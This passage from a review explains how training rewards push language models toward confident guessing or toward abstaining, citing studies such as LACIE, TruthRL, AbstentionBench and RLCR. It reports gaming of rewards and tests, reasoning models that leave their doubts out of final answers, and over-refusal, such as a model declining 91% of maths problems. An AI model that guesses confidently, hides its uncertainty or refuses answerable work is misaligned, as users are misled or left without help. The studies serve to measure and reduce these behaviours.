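4. Train the language model on the corrected scores, with some prompts that ask for a confidence.

The second method, PPO-C, keeps the old reward model. It removes the stated confidence, scores the bare answer as r, and compares r with a running average m of recent scores. With the stated confidence s on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward is

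r + 2 · (r − m) · (s − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 1. An answer that scores 2 gets a reward of 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 if it states 20%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.8 at 90% and 0.6 at 20%. So stating high confidence raises the reward only when the answer scores above average.

These are the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly:

| Training | Everyday knowledge: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
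|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 12% | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 11% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| PPO with confidence prompts, uncorrected reward | 77% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| PPO-M | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 12% | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| PPO-C | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.53 |

Both methods reduced ECE, and the models did about as well as ordinary PPO models on tests of general conversation, but AUROC stayed close to chance. For example, after PPO-C, the model got only one in ten mathematics problems right, but its ECE of 0.80 implies that it still stated roughly 90% confidence on average. The correction brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy on the easier questions but hardly helped it recognise the hard ones.

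The reward design helps explain this. Neither method checks whether an answer is true. PPO-M treats the answer raters chose as the one that deserves confidence, and PPO-C does the same for any answer that scores above average, so a persuasive error can still earn a reward for high confidence. The PPO-C reward is also linear in s, so it is highest at 100% for any above-average answer and at 0% for any below-average one. Like the unsquared distance |q − a|, it is not a proper scoring rule, and it gives the model no reason to state 70%.

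Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. They recorded a reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, for answers with and without a hedge. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction associated with hedging, then removed that component from the activations before the model computed its score. The corrected models favoured unhedged wording on questions where they could identify the right answer and hedged wording where they could not. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

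A similar correction for stated confidence was less reliable. For one reward model, the correlation between the confidence label it favoured (low, medium or high) and whether it had identified the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because the correction removed useful information along with the bias. A half-strength version avoided this drop but brought almost no gain. Fein and colleagues did not train language models on the corrected scores, so it is unknown how the correction would affect what a chatbot writes.

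### LACIE: training a speaker against a listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, replaced the rater's preference with two separate judgements: whether the answer is true, and whether a listener would believe it. Their method works as follows:

1. A *speaker* model writes ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions and expresses its confidence in its own way.
2. A program compares each answer with the known solution.
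3. A *listener* model estimates the probability that it would accept the answer. The researchers blank out the answer itself, so the listener has to judge by the wording.
4. The program counts an answer as accepted if this probability is above the median, and then ranks the speaker's answers to each question.
5. The speaker trains on about 14,000 ranked pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more probable relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

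Right answers that the listener accepts and wrong answers that it rejects tie for the top rank, followed by right answers that it rejects and then wrong answers that it accepts. If these ranks were worth 2, 1 and 0 points, a speaker with probability p of being right would expect 2p points for sounding sure and being accepted, and p + 2(1 − p) for sounding unsure and being rejected. Sounding sure would then score higher only if p were above two thirds. DPO uses only the order of the ranks, so the real method has no exact threshold, but it gives the speaker a reason to hedge when it is likely to be wrong.

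For Mistral 7B, training with a listener raised the AUROC of the listener's acceptance probabilities from 0.54 to 0.74 and lowered ECE from 0.15 to 0.12. Training the same model to prefer right answers, without a listener, raised AUROC only to 0.58. The model trained with a listener also gave no answer to 25% of the questions, up from 0.8%, although its training data contained no abstentions. It tended to abstain where the original model was often wrong.

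The improvement carried over to human listeners. Five people judged the model's answers to trivia questions, and the researchers excluded questions the judges already knew the answer to. The judges accepted 32 wrong answers out of 79 replies from the model before training, and 17 out of 78 after. The number of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 31 to 30. On a separate test of common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while the share of informative ones fell from 99% to 90%.

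The evidence is limited to five people and one small model, and the extra caution had drawbacks. When asked which number-one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the original model correctly named "Upside Down", but the trained one said it was not familiar with her work. The trained model could also be rude when confident, adding "Duh" to a correct answer about Pearl Harbor. A listener can only accept or reject an answer, so the method gives the speaker little incentive to distinguish 70% confidence from 95%. The method also depends on questions with known answers, because a listener that judges only the wording can't tell whether a claim is true.

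## Rewarding correct answers, penalising errors and crediting abstention

A human rater may reward a confident error because she can't check it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids this problem, because a program checks every answer. But under the usual correctness-only reward, "I don't know" earns no more than an error. Developers can change this by penalising errors or by giving credit for abstaining.

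### Why guessing pays

If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

Abstaining earns 0, so answering has a higher expected score whenever p, the probability of being correct, is above zero. Even a model that picks a stranger's birthday at random expects 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any question scored this way, some answer beats abstaining as long as the grader accepts at least one of a finite list of possible answers. At least one answer on the list must then have a chance of being right.

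GRPO turns this incentive into a change in behaviour. Suppose it samples eight replies to a question, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are abstentions. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and every other reply gets −0.58. Abstentions and errors get the same advantage, but the six attempted answers average +0.19, so the update makes answering more likely. A group without a right answer produces no update, so a correctness-only reward can discourage abstention or leave it unchanged, but never reinforce it.

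### What correctness-only training does to abstention

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, measured the effect by training two small open models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions. One version of the reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, which in GRPO is equivalent to 1 and 0. They then tested the models on four sets of questions, with no documents to consult. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on about 15% of the questions before training and on none afterwards. Its share of right answers rose from 32% to 37%, but its share of wrong answers rose about twice as much, from 53% to 63%.

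*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that have no right answer, drawn from 20 datasets. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog but omits the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for the missing detail or points out what is wrong with the question.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. On most kinds of question, the model abstained more often after fine-tuning on examples and after preference training than the base model did. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then reduced abstention. The exception was questions with missing context, on which abstention had already fallen sharply during fine-tuning on examples. The researchers suggest that the examples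 may have included too few such questions.

They also compared two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary chat models they were made from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where they were more accurate. This is weaker evidence about the reward's effect, because both models learned to reason by imitating text from other reasoning models. They may have learned from that text to always answer, without receiving a correctness-only reward themselves.

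The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. When a key fact was removed from a mathematics problem, models often invented it and carried on. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally represent that a problem has no solution but do not report this. A reward that checks only the final answer does not train a model to repeat its doubts there. When Kirichenko and colleagues increased the reasoning budget of one of the reasoning models from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it got more answerable questions right but abstained no more often on the unanswerable ones, and on one test it abstained less. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

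### When reasoning improves stated confidence

Reasoning models nevertheless tend to state better-calibrated confidence when asked. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat versions of the same models on six question sets. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration. On trivia questions, for example, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was about as accurate as the chat version (82% against 81%). But its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.08 for the chat version, and its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.68.

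Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the reasoning, in which a model tries alternatives and goes back over its steps. The calibration of its stated confidence improved as the reasoning went on and worsened when the researchers cut those parts of the reasoning from the text. Ordinary chat models also improved when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning.

These results are compatible with AbstentionBench because the two studies measured different behaviour. Yoon and colleagues asked models for their confidence on answerable questions, while Kirichenko and colleagues observed whether models volunteered doubt about unanswerable ones. Reasoning may give a model better evidence about its own answer while its training doesn't encourage it to mention that evidence unprompted. Three of the six reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested rarely considered their confidence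 until the researchers forced them to.

On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a hard multiple-choice test, the reasoning models' confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 to 0.59). The study compared finished models, so it can't show whether correctness-only rewards contributed to the gains or whether the longer reasoning would have produced them under any reward.

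### How an error penalty sets a threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · L

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so answering pays if

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

The value t is the *confidence threshold*. The table shows how it rises with the penalty, and what an answer is worth if it has a 60% or an 80% chance of being right.

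| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score at p = 60% | Expected score at p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer when the penalty for an error, L, is 1 or 3 points and abstain when it is 9. If the model isn't allowed to abstain, its best choice is the most probable answer, whatever L is.

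Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and an error earns 0, then subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t). The error penalty L is therefore t/(1 − t), so giving three quarters of a point for abstaining is equivalent to an error penalty of 3.

In GRPO, the threshold appears without anyone measuring the model's confidence. Take the same eight replies, with two right, four wrong and two abstentions, and set L to 1:

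| Reply | Number | Advantage, correctness-only | Advantage, error penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| Wrong | 4 | −0.58 | −0.90 |
| Abstention | 2 | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Average of the six attempts | | +0.19 | −0.10 |

The update now makes abstention more likely. An abstention scores 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean reward is negative, which happens when the share of attempts that are right is below L/(1 + L). Here that share is one third and the threshold is one half. If four of the six attempts had been right, the mean would have been positive and the update would have made abstention less likely.

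This three-way reward meets a condition that the correctness-only reward fails, because admitting ignorance now scores higher than an error. But hedges still don't affect the score, so the reward can teach a model when to answer, but not to word an answer that is 76% likely to be right differently from one that is 99% likely.

### Tests as rewards for developers

Benchmark scores affect a model's parameters indirectly, because developers use them to choose training data and methods and to decide which version of a model to release. Suppose two versions differ only in that one abstains when it is uncertain and the other guesses. The version that guesses will get some extra questions right, so a developer who selects for accuracy will keep it.

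Most prominent tests reward guessing over abstaining. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors. So an invented answer can outscore an honest abstention there too.

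Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who guess in exams. People also learn outside school that it can be better to admit doubt, but models are always in "test-taking" mode. The comparison fits the experiments on human listeners, who trusted a speaker less after a confident mistake. An accuracy score includes no such penalty.

OpenAI published an example using SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, in its September 2025 summary of Kalai and colleagues' work:

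| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than the newer model, even though it made almost three times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would put the newer model ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, the newer model still answered too often, since fewer than half of its answers were right.

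Kalai and colleagues later reran both models and also tried telling them to make their best guess when unsure. With that instruction, the newer model's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. The ordinary accuracy score had therefore ranked the newer model lower even though it knew slightly more. The newer model had also abstained on the right questions, since it had been right on about 43% of those it chose to answer, while guessing on nearly all the rest gained it correct answers on only about 9% of them.

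The survey shows what tests reward but doesn't measure how much the tests influence developers. OpenAI's newer model abstained far more than its older one, even though this lowered its score on a well-known test, so developers don't always follow the incentive. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models also rank an abstention above a wrong answer, but they don't quantify the difference, so they don't set a threshold for abstaining.

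Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten tests in the survey, has models state their confidence and reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues object that this can't replace a penalty on errors, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Its users would still have to read and discard a false answer every time.

### Stating the penalty in the question

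A model can adjust to a penalty only if it has been told about it. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, test questions that explain how the answers will be scored. The instructions can be to guess freely on one test and to abstain below 90% confidence on another.

To see how open rubrics would change developers' incentives, they tested four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. They ran each model alone and with a simple consistency check that works as follows:

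1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the program returns the first answer. If not, it returns "I don't know".

When the rubric's instruction was to guess freely, abstaining was pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers. Each cell shows the score without the check, then the score with it.

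| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Accuracy, told to guess freely | Score, told of a penalty equivalent to L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a rubric, the check reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer trying to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. With a rubric, it improved every score. Part of this improvement comes from using a different check on the tests without a penalty. But the proposal is meant to allow this, since a system can switch between guessing and abstaining only if the question specifies which to do.

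The models took some account of the stated penalty. At L = 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when it wasn't told the penalty and 0.18 when it was, and Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, the models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they didn't abstain enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. A negative score means that a model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it attempted at L = 3, and fewer than 90% at L = 9.

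Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to penalties. They told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error, and tested them on school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

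The wording of the instructions probably doesn't explain the difference. Kalai and colleagues told models how much credit they would get for abstaining, but got similar results in a small trial with penalties. The kind of question may matter more. A model asked for an obscure date it hasn't learned may give some probability to several dates, while one that has just worked through a calculation has a single result and a written argument for it. Neither study tested this explanation.

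Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics have a practical weakness, since people who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how serious an error would be. A model also has to judge the stakes itself, and a test that always states them doesn't measure whether it can.

### Training with three-way rewards

Stating a penalty for errors in the prompt has a limited effect on models that learned to answer every question. Wei et al. and Mohamadi et al. instead put the penalty into the training reward.

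Wei and colleagues used the same models, questions and GRPO algorithm as in their correctness-only experiment, but gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They also tried giving abstentions −0.5 or +0.5. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected reward of 2p − 1. This is higher than the reward for abstaining when p is above 50% if abstentions get 0, 25% if they get −0.5 and 75% if they get +0.5. For comparison, the researchers included R-Tuning, an older method that samples 256 answers to each training question and fine-tunes the model to answer "I don't know" to the questions it never gets right.

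These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, when the model could read retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Correctness-only reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Three-way, abstaining earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-way, abstaining earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-way, abstaining earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

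Compared with the correctness-only reward, the standard three-way reward halved the errors and lost fewer than four correct answers per hundred questions. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model with the three-way reward abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%, while the model with the correctness-only reward was wrong nearly every time. Without retrieved documents, the three-way reward cut Llama's average error rate on the four sets of questions from 53% to 21% and left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 31%. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell more, from 23% to 19%.

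Wei and colleagues conclude that abstentions should earn 0. But they rank the models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the reward that the version trained with 0 maximises. If each abstention added half a point to the score, the version trained with +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 to 49.2. The best credit for abstaining depends on how much errors and missing answers harm the user.

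Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty instead. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles in which the solver has to work out which people on an island always tell the truth and which always lie. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its errors fell to a few per cent.

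They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics. The last two columns show each version's score, which is right answers minus L times wrong answers, for two values of the penalty L.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
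| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

The model trained with each penalty scored best of the three models under that penalty. A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors but also lost one right answer per hundred problems. A penalty of 10 removed three quarters of the errors, but the model also stopped answering more than a quarter of the problems it would otherwise have got right.

### Too much abstention

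Under a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, a model may be right to decline a third of its questions. The version trained with this penalty abstained on 34 problems per hundred and got about 26 fewer right than the version trained without a penalty. If the two versions were otherwise equally skilled, the penalised version would have been right on about 75% of the problems it declined. That is below the 91% threshold for a penalty of 10, so declining them was correct, at least on average. The same behaviour would be a nuisance to a student who wants help with homework.

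R-Tuning plainly failed on school mathematics problems. It reduced Llama's errors on factual questions, but the resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems and got only 2.4% right, whereas the original model got 83% right. Fine-tuning had taught it to write "I don't know", but not when to do so outside factual questions. The model that Wei and colleagues trained with the three-way reward abstained on 2.7% of these problems and got 84.6% right. It had also been trained only on factual questions, but it was penalised for its own wrong answers and rewarded for its correct ones, so training encouraged it to keep answering when it could.

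Reinforcement learning can also go wrong if the penalty is too large. With a penalty of 20 on the logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues' model ended up abstaining on everything. With a penalty of 10, it was abstaining on 97% of the easier puzzles after 80 training steps, though this had fallen to about 10% by step 300. A likely reason is that the model was still poor at the puzzles early in training, so nearly every attempt lost points. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, the update is zero, so the model can't learn to answer even if it has become good enough. Starting with a low penalty and raising it gradually might avoid this, but Mohamadi and colleagues kept each penalty fixed.

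Users face different stakes, so ideally a single model would adjust to the penalty stated in its prompt. Two attempts to train such a model had little success. Mohamadi and colleagues drew a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 at random for each mathematics problem and included it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points for separately trained models. The model also did slightly worse than one trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five.

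The other attempt, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), drew the threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to t/(1 − t). The threshold had little effect on the model, which refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The choice of thresholds may partly explain this, because the penalty grows without limit as t approaches 1. Its average over all thresholds is therefore infinite, so a model whose behaviour doesn't depend on the threshold does best by always abstaining. The researchers had more success when they averaged the reward over all thresholds, which turns it into a score for a stated probability.

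A model that abstains may answer correctly if it tries again. Mohamadi and colleagues took the model trained on puzzles with a penalty of 1 and asked it again, up to 64 times, whenever it abstained. Its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, while its errors roughly doubled, to about 7%. This suggests that the model often abstained because one line of reasoning had failed rather than because the puzzle was beyond its ability. On competition mathematics, they gave each problem to the most cautious model first, then to the next most cautious, until one answered. This got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 attempts per problem, almost as good as the 91.1% from a majority vote among 16 answers by the model trained without a penalty.

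### Current models on tests that penalise errors

Some newer tests subtract points for errors. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses the same scoring in its own test of factual knowledge, which covers subjects such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *AA-Omniscience* that only three leading models scored above zero when the test began in November 2025. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro leading with 13 points out of a possible 100.

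Scores have since risen steeply. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version in use in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67 points. This version dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than before. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.1, from an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The *hallucination rate* is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully correct, including abstentions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures. They are approximate, as are the hallucination rates for the two Claude models.

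| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | about 0 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

Most of the improvement comes from greater knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 answers twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5 did, but it abstains no more often. On the questions it doesn't answer correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining.

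Other current models guess much less. Two versions of Gemini 4 have hallucination rates of 4%, the lowest on the current leaderboard. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, and an even smaller one, MiniCPM5-1B, had a rate of 1% on the earlier leaderboard. A low rate is not enough to make a model useful, because a model can achieve it by declining to answer almost every question. The net score therefore also counts right answers.

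A net score still deducts as much for an error as it adds for a correct answer. With the same answers, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 43 if each error lost 3 points and about −29 if each lost 9. The model might abstain more if told that the penalty was higher, but a test with a single penalty can't show whether it would.

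## Rewards that score the stated confidence

A fixed penalty for errors can teach a model when to answer, but not how much confidence to express. Developers can teach this by having the model state a probability and making the reward depend on it. Damani and colleagues did this with *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier score from the correctness-only reward.

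### The RLCR reward

The prompt tells the model to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with the known solution, reads the confidence q, and computes

reward = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 2q − q², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

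p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence q affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p. As with any proper scoring rule, the best confidence to state is therefore the true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the most probable answer earns the highest expected reward. If 1869 has a 60% chance of being the right year and 1859 has a 30% chance, their expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09.

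The table shows what the model can expect if it answers 1869 and states different confidences.

| Stated confidence q | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Stating 95% instead of 60% raises the reward by 0.16 when the answer is right and lowers it by 0.54 when it is wrong. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 95% therefore lowers the expected reward by about 0.12. Under a correctness-only reward, every stated confidence would have the same expected reward of 0.6.

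Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also favour the most probable answer if the score is bounded and correctness carries enough weight. The logarithmic score is unbounded, so a model can get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer.

### How the update teaches calibration

Training uses only whether each reply was right, not p itself, so calibration has to emerge from many such results. Suppose GRPO draws four replies to the Suez question. Damani and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean of 0.17.

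| Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1869, 90% confident | 0.99 | +0.82 |
| 1859, 90% confident | −0.81 | −0.98 |
| 1869, 50% confident | 0.75 | +0.58 |
| 1859, 50% confident | −0.25 | −0.42 |

The confident right answer has the highest advantage of the four, but the two replies at 90% average −0.08 and the two at 50% average +0.08. On balance, the update therefore moves the model towards stating 50%, which matches the share of replies that were right. It also raises the probability of 1869 relative to 1859, as a correctness-only reward would.

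In the actual training, each group had 32 replies, and the questions varied in difficulty. To earn a high reward across all the questions, a model has to link its confidence to something it can detect in the question or in its own reasoning.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from two different paragraphs. They deleted one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often had too little information to answer. They then tested it on 1,000 questions with both paragraphs present and on six question sets it had not trained on, covering trivia, obscure facts, everyday knowledge, science and mathematics.

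One baseline was the same base model, trained with a correctness-only reward and asked for its confidence afterwards. Another added a second model of the same size, trained as a classifier to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
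| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness-only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness-only, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness stated nearly 100% confidence on almost every HotpotQA question but was wrong on 37% of them, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03. The two models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, which is well within the margin of error.

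Stating 62% confidence on every question would also have given a low ECE, but its Brier score would have been 0.24. RLCR's score of 0.21 was modestly better, so its confidence did help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. On test questions with deleted paragraphs, its AUROC rose to 0.80, probably because a missing paragraph is a reason for doubt that is easy to spot.

In MIT EECS's announcement of the work, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, co-author Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The table supports this for the unfamiliar sets, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, however, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model got more answers right while remaining almost certain of all of them.

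RLCR differs from ordinary training in both its reward and its prompt, which gives the model an instruction to analyse its uncertainty. To separate their effects, Damani and colleagues gave the analysis prompt to the model trained for correctness alone, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09 and its replies shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

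On mathematics, models trained on 15,000 problems had an ECE of 0.26 with the correctness-only reward and 0.10 with RLCR, at almost the same accuracy (72.9% and 72.7%). The classifier matched RLCR's ECE here and separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.78 against 0.67). RLCR's analyses of mathematics problems were often generic. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1 that were more specific, AUROC rose to 0.78. But accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell to 43.8%, largely because the model started putting arbitrary numbers in the answer space. Adding an instruction not to do this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

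How much RLCR improves calibration depends on the starting model. On HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.38 after correctness-only training and 0.09 after RLCR. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-8B, which had an ECE of 0.36 after correctness-only training and 0.23 after RLCR.

Another group has found that RLCR can reduce accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of mathematics problems and added harder competition problems to the tests. Their RLCR model got 54.8% right with an ECE of 0.22, compared with 56.9% and 0.40 for correctness-only training. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell much more, from 59.5% to 52.1%.

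These results don't contradict the proof, which describes the best possible policy, not the one that limited training reaches. The p² formula suggests a possible reason for the loss, although nobody has tested it. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 15% adds 0.10 to the expected correctness-only reward but only 0.02 to the expected RLCR reward, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. RLCR therefore rewards a model less for improving on problems it rarely solves.

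### What remains miscalibrated

RLCR's average ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is half the base model's but still large. Its calibration was worst on the sets with the lowest and the highest accuracy. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, the model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34, which indicates overconfidence. On everyday knowledge, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30, which indicates underconfidence. If all the error on each set went in one direction, the model's average stated confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on everyday knowledge.

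The model's confidence moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. It seems to have stayed close to the levels that suited HotpotQA, where the model answered 44% of questions correctly when paragraphs had been deleted and 62% when none had. On trivia, where accuracy was a similar 61%, ECE was only 0.06.

The correctness-only model had a much lower ECE on everyday knowledge (0.09), but only because it stated nearly 100% confidence on easy questions. Its AUROC there was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

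The RLCR model's confidences could also be inconsistent with one another. Damani and colleagues sampled several replies to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added up those averages. Only one answer can be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar datasets.

### From abstention penalties to a confidence reward

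The RLCR reward is closely related to the error penalties used to teach abstention. Under those penalties, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence threshold. If the model instead always answers and states a confidence q, and a program shows the answer only when q is at least t, the same rule gives the program's decision a score at each threshold.

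A reward for q can then average these scores over all thresholds. If threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), so that low thresholds count more, the averages are

- right answer: ∫₀^q 2(1 − t) dt = 2q − q²
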